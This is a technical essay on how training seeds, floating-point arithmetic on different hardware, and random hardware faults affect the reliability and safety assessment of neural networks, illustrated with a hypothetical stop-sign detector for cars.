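*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) showed that seeds differ little in intrinsic quality, contrary to Picard's conclusion that some are better than others. Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some of the networks were better, those that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. But the quarter that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the network that scored best on the first half was no better than average on the second.

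Jordan's explanation is that every image has its own probability of fooling a newly trained network. Most images fool hardly any, while one borderline image in the test set fooled 64% of them. Suppose that for each network, an error on one image says nothing about errors on other images, as if each image had its own weighted coin. If image i has an error probability of εᵢ and there are n images, the variance of the test score is

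(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, even if all the networks are equally good. The observed value was 0.149 points. Only the excess variance can reflect real differences in quality, which gives them a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Using unrounded figures, Jordan put the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.033 points. Training variation therefore makes very little difference to average accuracy on ordinary images.

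Jordan found two exceptions, and both matter for safety. The first is test data that differ from the training data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Snow or a foreign sign design could have a similar effect on the stop-sign network. The second is unstable training. When he adapted a large pre-trained language model to a new task 1,000 times, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 points for a smaller model of the same family.

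### The same average for different people

A model's average accuracy can also stay stable across training runs while its answers for individual cases change. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times to predict whether heart-attack patients would die within 30 days. Neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, often had similar overall accuracy, but the networks' risk estimates for the same patient varied far more between training runs. Changing only the seed moved individual estimates about as much as drawing a new training set. This instability was greatest near the thresholds at which doctors would change the treatment.

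Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, 2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging networks, 50 for each combination of dataset and design. Training within each group of 50 differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. In one group, accuracies differed by up to 16 points, but only two of the 1,000 networks in the main set were statistically distinguishable from the best in their group. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound.

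For the stop-sign network, this means that retraining would barely change how many signs it missed across the country but would change which ones. Someone who drives past a faded sign every morning depends on whether the frozen network happens to recognise it.

### Certified robustness varies far more than accuracy

Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no change up to a given small size alters the network's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much it depends on the seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their seeds. They then ran a leading verification program on 100 test images from each dataset, allowing it five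 minutes per image and network to prove that changing every pixel by up to ε could not change the answer.

| Dataset | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | ε | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation of certified robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.057 | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.057 | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.057 | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.198 | 0.0003 to 0.0008 | 77.3% down to 48.4% | 4.9 to 6.3 |
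| Mars frost | 0.198 | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

Le and Cao report a gap of 83 points between the most and the least robust MNIST network. They also stress that robustness varied up to 500 times as much as accuracy. This ratio is misleading because they stopped each training run once its test accuracy reached a set level (99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars), which kept the accuracies close together.

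The MNIST spread is nevertheless too large to be explained by chance in the test images. If successes on different images were independent, testing on 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points from chance alone, far below 28.9. Le and Cao also found a correlation of between 96.6% and 98.9% between results on the first 50 images and the last 50. Networks that were more robust on one half tended to be more robust on the other, so these networks differ in quality in a way that Jordan's did not.

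The Mars result is weaker. The headline figure of 11.8 is the largest of six, and chance, with only 100 images, could account for most of the spread in the other five. The Mars correlations between the two halves ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%. The paper gives two different pairs of minimum correlations for MNIST and Mars, 96.6% and 31.1% in its results but 96.3% and 45.5% in its discussion of earlier research. The 45.5% figure matches one of the six Mars values, but the 96.3% figure matches none of the MNIST values.

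Ten networks are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the values follow a bell curve, the observed 11.8 is compatible with a true value from about 8 to 22. Some of the measured spread may also come from the five-minute limit, because an image counts as uncertified if the program runs out of time, even if no harmful change exists.

Le and Cao compare their figures with eleven papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of about 2 to 10 points, none with a confidence interval. They conclude that many of these improvements may be no larger than the effect of a lucky seed. They are right to ask for confidence intervals, but the comparison is loose because they trained their networks with an ordinary objective, while several of the eleven papers used methods designed to make networks provably robust, and results from those methods might vary less between seeds.

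### Driving and medicine

On practical tasks, the spread between training runs ranges from negligible to disastrous. *Eddeep* (2026) describes a network that corrects distortions in brain scans. Six training runs reached the same quality to within about half a percent, although one took far longer. The network may be so stable because it estimates only a few numbers that apply to the whole image.

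*A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* used five seeds to train a detector for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Depending on the seed, the detector found between 79.6% and 88.5% of the positive cases, so the worst network missed nearly twice as many as the best. The main results table shows the seed with the best overall score, but the paper also reports all five and recommends the average as the measure of expected performance. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* describes a system for grading Alzheimer's disease. Its accuracy was 29% with one seed and 53% with another, which suggests that the method doesn't work reliably.

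The choice of method can also affect how bad the worst run is. *Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* compared two training objectives for spleen segmentation over five seeds. The worst network trained with one objective misplaced the organ's surface by 11.5 mm on average, and the worst trained with the other misplaced it by 1.4 mm. An assessor who saw only one run of each could easily have missed this difference.

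Results for driving are mixed. In *CLOVER* (2026), three training runs of a system that plans a car's path differed by less than 0.02 points on a standard benchmark. The score averages many scenes, so, like accuracy, it could hide differences in individual scenes. Collisions are harder to compare because they are rare. *MOVER* (2026) reports between 18 and 31 collisions in about 15,000 checks for four versions of a planner, each trained once, and found no statistically significant difference between the versions. Training by trial and error seems even less stable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of repeated runs of a simulated driving task. Within a pair, the reward differed by as much as 47%, and in four of the five pairs the safety cost differed by more than a factor of two at some point in training.

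### Does a frozen network's history matter?

One objection to measuring variation between training runs is that the manufacturer submits a single frozen network rather than a training recipe, and an assessor can test that network directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* notes that its counts of errors caught and missed are exact for the one network that produced them, and that more seeds would only show whether similarly trained networks behave the same way. Similarly, if a program has proved that one network withstands small changes to an image, the proof holds even if nine networks trained the same way from other seeds fail on that image.

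The objection is right about what a test measures. It would settle the question if the team had trained only one network, the assessor could test everything that matters, and nobody ever replaced the network or relied on a second one as a backup, but none of these conditions is safe to assume.

### Picking the best of ten

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stop-sign team trains ten networks, each with a true error rate of 1%. The team tests each on 10,000 images, and all errors are independent. Each network is expected to make 100 errors, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9.95. The lowest of ten values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The best-scoring network is expected to make about 100 − 1.54 × 9.95 ≈ 85 errors, so the team would report an error rate of about 0.85%. On new images, its expected error rate is still 1%.

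This small difference affects acceptance decisions more than its size suggests. If the acceptance limit is 0.9%, a network with a true error rate of 1% has about a 17% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of ten such networks passes is about 84%.

The calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect when all ten networks are tested on the same images, as they normally would be. Most of the networks then tend to get the same hard images wrong, so their scores are closer together than if their errors were independent. For a task with two possible answers, such as "stop" and "no stop", Jordan derives a variance of approximately the error rate divided by 2n, about half the usual figure. The expected error rate of the best of the ten would then be about 0.89%.

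Researchers disagree about whether choosing a seed is legitimate. Le and Cao call it unsound, while *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) counts it among the safe uses, as one more setting to tune. Testing the chosen network again on images that played no part in the choice largely resolves the dispute, because the choice then cannot bias the reported figure. Jordan's evidence suggests that choosing a seed will do little to improve ordinary accuracy. It could greatly improve certified robustness, at least on MNIST, where networks that were robust on one half of the images stayed robust on the other half. Le and Cao object that a network whose robustness depends on its seed has probably not learned the structure of the task. They may be right, but a proof about the network would still be valid.

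Teams can't easily guarantee fresh test images, because they also select seeds without meaning to. Picard points out that each time researchers adjust a setting and retrain, they draw another random result, even if the adjustment has no effect. A team that keeps the best-scoring network from months of small changes has tried many more than ten networks, and may have no record of how many.

### Properties that nobody tested

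In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave the name "underspecification" to the problem that training data and a test score don't determine how a network behaves elsewhere. According to the summary of their work in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), one training recipe can yield networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues therefore want to judge a network's credibility by stress tests rather than ordinary accuracy. Le and Cao's MNIST networks, for example, had the same accuracy but very different robustness.

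The assessor should run stress tests on the frozen network for any condition that someone has thought of. But nobody can list every condition on the road, and a network's passing one stress test is weak evidence that it will pass the next. When Jordan compared his 1,000 ImageNet networks on several unusual datasets, how well a network did relative to the others on one dataset was almost unrelated to how well it did on most of the others. The exception was a pair of datasets that both contained many sketches. A stop-sign network that does well in a test with snow may therefore have no advantage in low sun.

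Here an assessor can learn something from retraining that they couldn't learn from testing a single network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five stop-sign networks all miss about 1% of ordinary signs, but miss 3%, 4%, 7%, 11% and 15% of signs under snow. The frozen network's 3% may be accurate, but the spread shows that the networks did not learn how to handle snow from the training data, and that this one happened to do well. Its good result with light snow is then weaker evidence about heavy snow than it would be if all five had scored 3%.

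### When the network is replaced

When the team trains a new version, results for the old network won't automatically carry over. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced one network design with a larger one and compared the two on each image. For chest X-rays, average accuracy hardly changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%. But 5.2% of the images switched between getting the same answer from all 50 networks of a design and getting an answer that depended on the seed. Some patients whom every network of the old design had diagnosed correctly now got a diagnosis that depended on the seed.

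Adapting an existing network does not rule out this variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers further trained language models on harmless data with five different seeds. In the most extreme case, a model scored 0.73 on a test of harmful answers with one seed and 0.82 with another. Continuing from existing weights probably still causes less variation than starting again, since Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be much more stable.

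Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces the changes. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, while two groups of ten disagreed on 2.9%. However, the car would have to run ten networks for each image. Summers and Dinneen also combined snapshots from a single training run and averaged the answers over altered copies of each image. This reduced variability by up to 61% with no extra training, but it also needs more computation in use.

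This is compatible with the frozen-network view if every new version goes through the full set of tests. But a manufacturer can't justify keeping the old certificate for a new version just by showing that average accuracy is unchanged.

### Two networks that fail together

Engineers often add a second component so that a single failure does no harm. If two stop-sign networks each missed 1% of signs independently, both would miss the same sign only once in 10,000 signs. Training the second network with a new seed seems like an easy way to make the errors independent.

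Measurements show that the networks' errors are not independent. Summers and Dinneen's networks each had an error rate of about 10% and disagreed on 10.7% of images. Two networks' error rates add up to about 20%, which counts each shared error twice. The networks disagree on every image that exactly one of them gets wrong, so these images make up at most 10.7% of the total. Shared errors must therefore make up at least (20 − 10.7) / 2 ≈ 4.7% of images, whereas independence would predict 1%.

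Researchers have repeatedly found that two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as either is wrong. Jordan proves that this follows if the networks are well calibrated as a group, so that, for example, about 30% of the images that 30% of the networks call a cat really are cats. For a task with two possible answers, half of each network's errors are then shared with the other. Two stop-sign networks with error rates of 1% would both be wrong on 0.5% of images, 50 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. This is consistent with Jordan's finding of independent errors, which concerns one network's errors on different images rather than two networks' errors on the same image.

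Safety engineers met the same problem in ordinary software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if the failures were independent, partly because people with similar training misread the same parts of a specification. Networks trained with different seeds have even more in common, because they have the same design and training images.

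*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) shows how to measure the overlap for systems that combine several detectors in a car. No voting scheme can recover an object that every detector gets wrong, so the shared errors set an upper limit on reliability. The share of cases that every detector gets right is the lower limit. For the two stop-sign networks, the upper limit is 99.5%. At least one network is wrong on 1.5% of images, so the lower limit is 98.5%, and the voting rule determines where the system falls between the two. Nagao and Machida also combine different designs and different cameras, which should give a second detector a better chance of detecting what the first one missed. A manufacturer who claims that two networks fail independently can check this by running both on the same labelled images and counting the signs that both miss.

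## Why can one network give different outputs on different hardware?

Every car that carries the frozen stop-sign network has the same weights, but the same picture can get slightly different scores on two machines, or on one machine after a software update. This arithmetic variation can occur even when every chip works correctly, because computers round most of the results they calculate, and the rounding depends on how they organise the calculation.

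### How rounding makes the order matter

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. The number 100,000,001 does not exist there, and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. This gives two different answers to the same sum:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

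(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so rounding loses nothing.

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and dividing such a sum differently usually changes only its last digits. Han (2026), in *Mojo*, divided one sum of 100,000 made-up financial risks in 200 different ways and got eight different totals. The largest and smallest differed by less than 0.001, on a total of about 590 billion. Such a difference matters only if a later step magnifies it or compares the result with a threshold.

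### From the parallel sum to the car's chip

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads that work at the same time, then combines their partial totals. GPUs differ in the number and size of their processing units, so software divides the work differently on each type, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). If the software combines the partial totals in a fixed order, the result repeats on the same machine. With atomic operations, each thread instead adds its partial total to a shared memory location as soon as it finishes, so the order, and therefore the result, can change from one run to the next.

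The software can also change the calculation without the developer's knowledge. Neural network libraries contain several small programs, called kernels, for the same operation, and select one automatically based on the input size and the state of the device. Han points out that a library upgrade may silently change the default kernel, so the developer's unchanged code can produce different numbers.

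Batch size, the number of inputs processed together, affects both the choice of kernel and the order of the sums. Engineers in a laboratory often test a network on dozens of images at a time to keep the processor busy, whereas a car may process each image as it arrives. The laboratory results then come from slightly different arithmetic than the car's.

Modern GPUs multiply matrices in dedicated circuits, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, and programmers can see only part of how these circuits add and round. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, which should come to 0.002. The Tensor Cores in NVIDIA's A100 chip return 0.0020, while those in its L40S return 0. *Hawkeye* also reports that chips of these two generations add products in the same structure, so the cause of the difference is not obvious.

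Many networks store numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. The next number after 1 that a format can represent is about 1.0000001 in single precision, 1.001 in the 16-bit format FP16, 1.008 in bfloat16 (also 16-bit), and 1.125 in a common 8-bit format. Wider gaps between numbers cause larger rounding errors, so changing the order of a sum affects the result more.

Converting the network for the car's chip rounds its weights, which changes the calculation even if every sum is done in the same order. The compiler may also merge neighbouring layers into one operation, which removes some rounding steps and moves others. These changes are identical in every car, so running the same picture twice in the car will not reveal them. The team has to compare the converted network with the original.

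### Image generators under different settings

*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi et al., 2026) measured these effects in six models that generate images from text. It compared each image generated alone with the image generated from the same description and seed in a batch, usually of eight. Exact repeats of a run always gave bit-identical images, but batching changed every image in most of the configurations tested.

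The table shows how similar the two versions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages come from sets of 100 descriptions, and a dash means the researchers give no figure.

| Model | bfloat16 | Weights stored as 8-bit integers | 8-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 1.00 (not identical) | 1.00 (not identical) | 0.89 |
| SDXL | 0.88 | – | – |
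| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0.88 | – | 0.86 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.40 to 0.44 | – | – |

HiDream-O1 was unaffected with 8-bit integers but changed considerably with 8-bit floating point, so the number of bits alone does not determine the result. Conde and colleagues suggest that this is because their integer versions only store the weights in 8 bits and convert them back to 16 bits before calculating. The 8-bit floating-point versions change the calculation itself. In one of these, they traced the first difference to a rounding scale shared by the whole batch. If a car processed its front and rear camera images together in this way, headlights behind the car could affect how the network rounds a picture of the stop sign ahead.

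Most of the changed images were as good as the originals, but one image of a scoreboard had correct digits when generated alone and wrong ones when generated in a batch. Changing the GPU had a similar effect to batching for Janus-Pro-7B, and none of its 100 images was identical on two types of NVIDIA GPU.

These figures probably overstate what would happen to the stop-sign network. Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro-7B, the two models most affected, build an image piece by piece. Each piece depends on the earlier ones, so if rounding changes one, all the later ones can change too. The other four models refine an image over dozens of steps. A typical recognition network calculates its answer in a single pass, so a small difference has fewer chances to grow.

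### When a decision changes

Before a language model chooses the next word, or part of a word, it gives every possible option a probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these probabilities varied. The researchers ran four models on four types of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, and processed each test question alongside others in batches of 2 to 16. They repeated each setting 50 times and tracked the ten most likely words at each step. The highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01 percentage points for about 90% of the tracked probabilities, but the gap reached 5 points for about 1%.

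The large gaps occurred at middling probabilities, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The cause is the last step of the calculation, which turns a raw score z into a probability. For a choice between two answers, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and a small change Δz in the raw score changes the probability by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δz

Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the stop-sign network's raw score varies by up to 0.01. A probability of 0.5 would change by up to 0.0025, but a probability of 0.99 would change by only up to about 0.0001.

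Raising the car's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 wouldn't avoid the problem, because any picture whose raw score lies within 0.01 of the threshold could still end up on the other side. The number of decisions at risk depends on how many pictures have scores that close. With a threshold of 0.5, these are the pictures with probabilities between 0.4975 and 0.5025. If 30 of 100,000 test pictures fall in this band, arithmetic variation can change at most 30 decisions. Once the team knows how far the raw scores can move, it can count these pictures from a single run. Fu and colleagues make a similar suggestion for language models.

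A changed decision on one picture may not change what the car does, because the camera photographs the same sign many times. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the car brakes after three detections in a row. If rounding turns the third detection into a miss, the count starts again and the car brakes three pictures later, a delay of 0.1 seconds, or about 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. A faded sign that scores close to the threshold in every picture is more serious, because the network might detect it on one type of chip and miss it on another.

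### What a proof covers

A proof that no small change to an image alters a frozen network's answer holds only for the arithmetic the proof assumes. Many verification programs implicitly assume exact real numbers, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, but the car calculates with rounded ones. Suppose a program proves that the score for a sign never falls below 0.5001, the car's rounding can shift scores by 0.0002, and the car ignores signs that score below 0.5. The car's score could then be 0.4999, and it would ignore the sign even though the proof is correct for exact numbers.

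The verification program also rounds its calculations, so its own errors could invalidate a proof. The program that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026 calculates in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. According to its developers, PyRAT, which came third in both years, produces results that remain valid despite rounding.

Rounding has also complicated the competition's scoring. A program can show that a property is false by supplying a counterexample, an input for which the network violates it. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that some programs left out the network's output for their counterexamples or gave one that differed from the organisers' calculation. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and calculated every output with one reference program.

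Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could both count as correct if one program proved the original property and another refuted a slightly relaxed version. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the reference output meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001, the program that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a program that claims a proof. Using a fixed version of the reference program makes the scoring repeatable, but the organisers concede that borderline cases have no "implementation-independent notion of validity". The reference program also runs on the processor of whichever machine each team chose, so the type of computer can vary.

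Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof is harder to catch. The 2025 competition therefore included networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Any proof reported for these networks probably came from a bug in the verification program.

A developer can allow for rounding by proving a stronger property. If the car's score never differs from the exact score by more than δ, a proof that the exact score is at least 0.5 + δ guarantees that the car's score is at least 0.5. Finding δ is difficult because it must bound the difference for every image the proof covers, and tests give only the largest difference observed so far.

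Another approach is to verify the program that performs the rounded arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates networks into plain C code and applies general software verifiers that can reason about each rounding. Half of the verifiers tested gave more than a negligible number of wrong verdicts. According to the paper, its published test problems have since led to the removal of most or all wrong verdicts from most leading verifiers, but the tools are still not ready for networks of realistic size. Even a correct proof about the C code applies to the car only if the compiler and the chip preserve the code's order of operations and its rounding.

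### Remedies and what they cost

PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, has a setting that permits only repeatable operations. Han estimates that it makes programs two to five times slower. If an operation has no repeatable version, the program stops with an error. Such settings don't make different types of GPU give the same results. Srivastava and colleagues used them with the same seed and software version, and three types of GPU still produced three different networks.

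A developer can avoid that problem by approving only one type of processor. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets customers check a language model's answer by running the model again. The service uses one GPU architecture, fixed software versions and a fixed order for each sum. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, all the results matched to the last bit, and the fixed-order operations ran at 95% to 98% of the usual speed. However, the company was testing its own product, and it used only two machines. When it compared two different types of GPU, no results matched.

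This remedy suits cars, because a manufacturer normally knows which processor each model contains. But when the supplier stops making the chip, the team has to test the network again on a replacement.

Making different chips give the same output takes more work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a library that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. The GPU can still calculate many numbers in a matrix product at once, because each is a separate sum and only the additions within a sum need a fixed order. The paper's introduction puts the extra time for large matrices below 30%, but its measurements give about 35% on one GPU and 60% to 70% on another. A language model with about a billion weights took 58% longer to run on a large GPU and 218% longer on a small one, which is discouraging for a car with limited computing power. RepOps also supports only single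 precision and one GPU at a time.

Badash and colleagues imitate the GPU's matrix units on an ordinary processor, leaving the GPU's own calculation unchanged. To find out how the units add, they gave a group of products very large values that cancel to zero. If the result was the same as with zeros in their place, the unit must have added that group together before combining it with the rest. Other tests showed how the units round and what precision they use internally. The emulator matched the GPU bit for bit on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. An assessor could use such a tool to check a result without owning the chip or slowing the original run. The check is likely to be slow, because software has to imitate specialised hardware. The published version covers three generations of NVIDIA chips, so a carmaker with another supplier would have to run the tests on its own chip.

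Integer arithmetic removes the cause of the problem because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits into the space reserved for it. The whole calculation has to use integers, so storing only the weights that way, as Emu3.5 does, is not enough because the calculations still use floating point. Every chip also has to round in the same way when it rescales the numbers between layers.

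Coarse numbers can also reduce accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues describe three networks that recognise German traffic signs and in which nearly all weights are +1 or −1. One also keeps 2,368 ordinary numbers and is 96.5% accurate, and another keeps 832 and is 95.3% accurate. The third keeps none and is 81.5% accurate, though its smaller input images may explain part of the gap. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are much finer and should reduce accuracy less.

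### Repeating the training on another machine

An assessor may also want to confirm that the frozen network came from the declared data and recipe. This requires repeating the training exactly, because a difference in one bit early in training can lead to a different network. To make this possible, Srivastava and colleagues calculate in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes most differences between GPUs, but it fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one machine becomes 2 and 2.5001 on another becomes 3. The developer therefore records which way these values were rounded, and the assessor's machine uses the record to round them the same way.

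This gave identical networks on three types of GPU, for both an image network and a language model. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the assessor 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is a bigger obstacle. The image network needed 96 megabytes of compressed records for each training step, so 100 passes through its 50,000 images in batches of 64 would need about 7.5 terabytes. The assessor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but nobody could predict which ones. Arun and colleagues object that the method assumes differences between GPUs stay within the extra digits, which nothing guarantees.

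### Exact equality or a tolerance

Bitwise reproducibility means getting exactly the same numbers from the same picture every time. If the laboratory computer and the car's computer produce the same bits, the rest of the car's software receives the same result from either. Two machines that agree on 10,000 pictures may still differ on the next one unless the design fixes the order and rounding of every operation. With such a design, the laboratory's test results also apply to the car's calculations. The outputs may still be wrong, because a network that misses a half-hidden sign in the laboratory will also miss it in the car when given the same picture.

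A mismatch between outputs is weak evidence of danger. Alves and colleagues compared two types of GPU whose outputs never matched exactly, but the raw scores differed by only about one part in ten million. Exact comparison is more useful for detecting changes, such as a different weight or library version. It can also expose some physical faults. Alves and colleagues traced mismatches in their tests to faulty memory and fixed the problem by turning on error correction.

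When exact equality is impossible, as between the original stop-sign network and its converted version, the only practical choice is to check that the scores agree within a tolerance. This shows that the scores for the tested pictures are close, but not that the decisions are the same. The team should therefore also report how many decisions changed, and choose the tolerance according to how many pictures score near the threshold. There is no special reason to use the verification competition's tolerance of 0.0001 for a car. A dishonest supplier could also exploit the tolerance, and Badash and colleagues warn that someone could hide small but harmful changes within it.

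Small permitted differences can also add up. Suppose the manufacturer compares each update of the car's software with the previous version and allows scores to differ by 0.002. After five updates, a score could differ by 0.01 from the score of the network the assessor tested, even though every comparison passed. Comparing each update with the original version prevents this.

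## How are hardware faults and execution time given probabilities?

Arithmetic variation arises in chips that work correctly. Chips also develop random hardware faults, and even a fault-free chip sometimes produces the right answer too late. Engineers have assigned probabilities to hardware faults for decades, and since about 2000 researchers have tried to do the same for execution time.

### Particle strikes, ageing and silent errors

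Neutrons from cosmic rays can hit a chip and flip a bit. This fault is transient because the chip is undamaged and the error disappears once the program overwrites the value. Ageing and manufacturing defects cause permanent faults, which can produce errors repeatedly for as long as the chip is in use, though often only with certain data.

Many faults have no effect, and error-correcting memory repairs some others. The chip may also detect a fault and stop the program. The most worrying outcome is silent data corruption, in which the chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

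Such errors are so rare that the best evidence comes from data centres with thousands of GPUs. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built checks into language model training at ByteDance. In 35 million GPU-hours, they found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, or about 510 incidents per billion GPU-hours. Only three incidents caused a visible failure. All 18 incidents came from permanent faults, but the faults did not show up every time. When the researchers ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong.

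Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Engineers found a quarter of the defects in tests before deployment, but 40% appeared only about a year into service. The vendor's analysis suggests that intensive computation had gradually changed the circuits' resistance. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more of them over time. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the errors because error correction protects it, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a flipped bit in GPU memory that error correction had missed.

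A single FIT figure suits faults that are equally likely in every hour of use, but the fault rate of the data-centre GPUs changed over time. Reliability engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, which *SISSA* (2024) divides into early failures, random failures and wear-out. The data-centre figures don't transfer directly to cars, because the GPUs ran at high load almost constantly, while a car's chip may run for only an hour or two a day. But a manufacturer who claims a constant rate should show that it still holds when the car is old.

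### From a raw fault rate to dangerous failures

Engineers measure how often particle strikes cause errors by running a chip in a neutron beam. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. An hour in the beam therefore equals nearly a billion hours of ordinary use, and one error per hour in the beam corresponds to about 1 FIT (one failure per billion hours). Faults caused by ageing need separate evidence. The result also applies only to the configuration tested. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) tested one small network on ten pictures, and states that its results do not show how other networks, or other copies of the same device, would behave.

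Most raw faults do no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stop-sign network's chip has 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which 2% would alter a safety-relevant output. The chip's safety mechanisms detect 90% of those, a share that engineers call the diagnostic coverage (DC). In the notation of *Functional safety* (2015), λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures and λ_DU the rate of those that go undetected:

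λ_D = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

λ_DU = (1 − DC) × λ_D = (1 − 0.9) × 20 = 2

The chip therefore contributes 2 FIT, a fifth of the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows at ASIL D. In the first section's fleet of 100,000 cars, that rate means one undetected dangerous failure every ten years. The limit also covers everything else the function depends on. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit rated at 3 FIT, which would leave 5 FIT for the camera and the remaining parts.

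The other 18 failures are safe only if the car reacts to them in time, for example by warning the driver. The detection circuit can fail too. A comparator that always outputs "equal" causes no trouble until its inputs differ, so ISO 26262 has a separate metric for such latent faults.

Both percentages affect the result as much as the raw rate does. If the coverage were 25% instead of 90%, the chip would contribute 15 FIT and exceed the limit by itself. Coverage that low is a real possibility for chips that rely on periodic tests. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults, the tests detected two, although this was a hard sample because all eight had already passed a screening. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular data. Faults can also go undetected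 between periodic tests. One of Meta's test programs takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet (Meta, 2025).

### Fault injection, or where the 2% comes from

Engineers estimate how many faults alter the output by corrupting a calculation on purpose and comparing the result with a fault-free run. They have to decide which faults to imitate, where and when to inject them, and what counts as a wrong output.

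Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, simulated an 8 × 8 grid of multiply-and-add units, the core of a common type of neural network accelerator. They ran ten image classifiers on it and injected about 42 million random transient faults, 500 per layer for each image. On average, 0.55% of the faults were critical, meaning that they changed the network's top answer, with a range of 0.11% to 1.00% across networks. When they used the simpler and more common method of flipping bits directly in the software's numbers, the average was 2.98%. That method leaves out the hardware, where many faults disappear before they reach those numbers.

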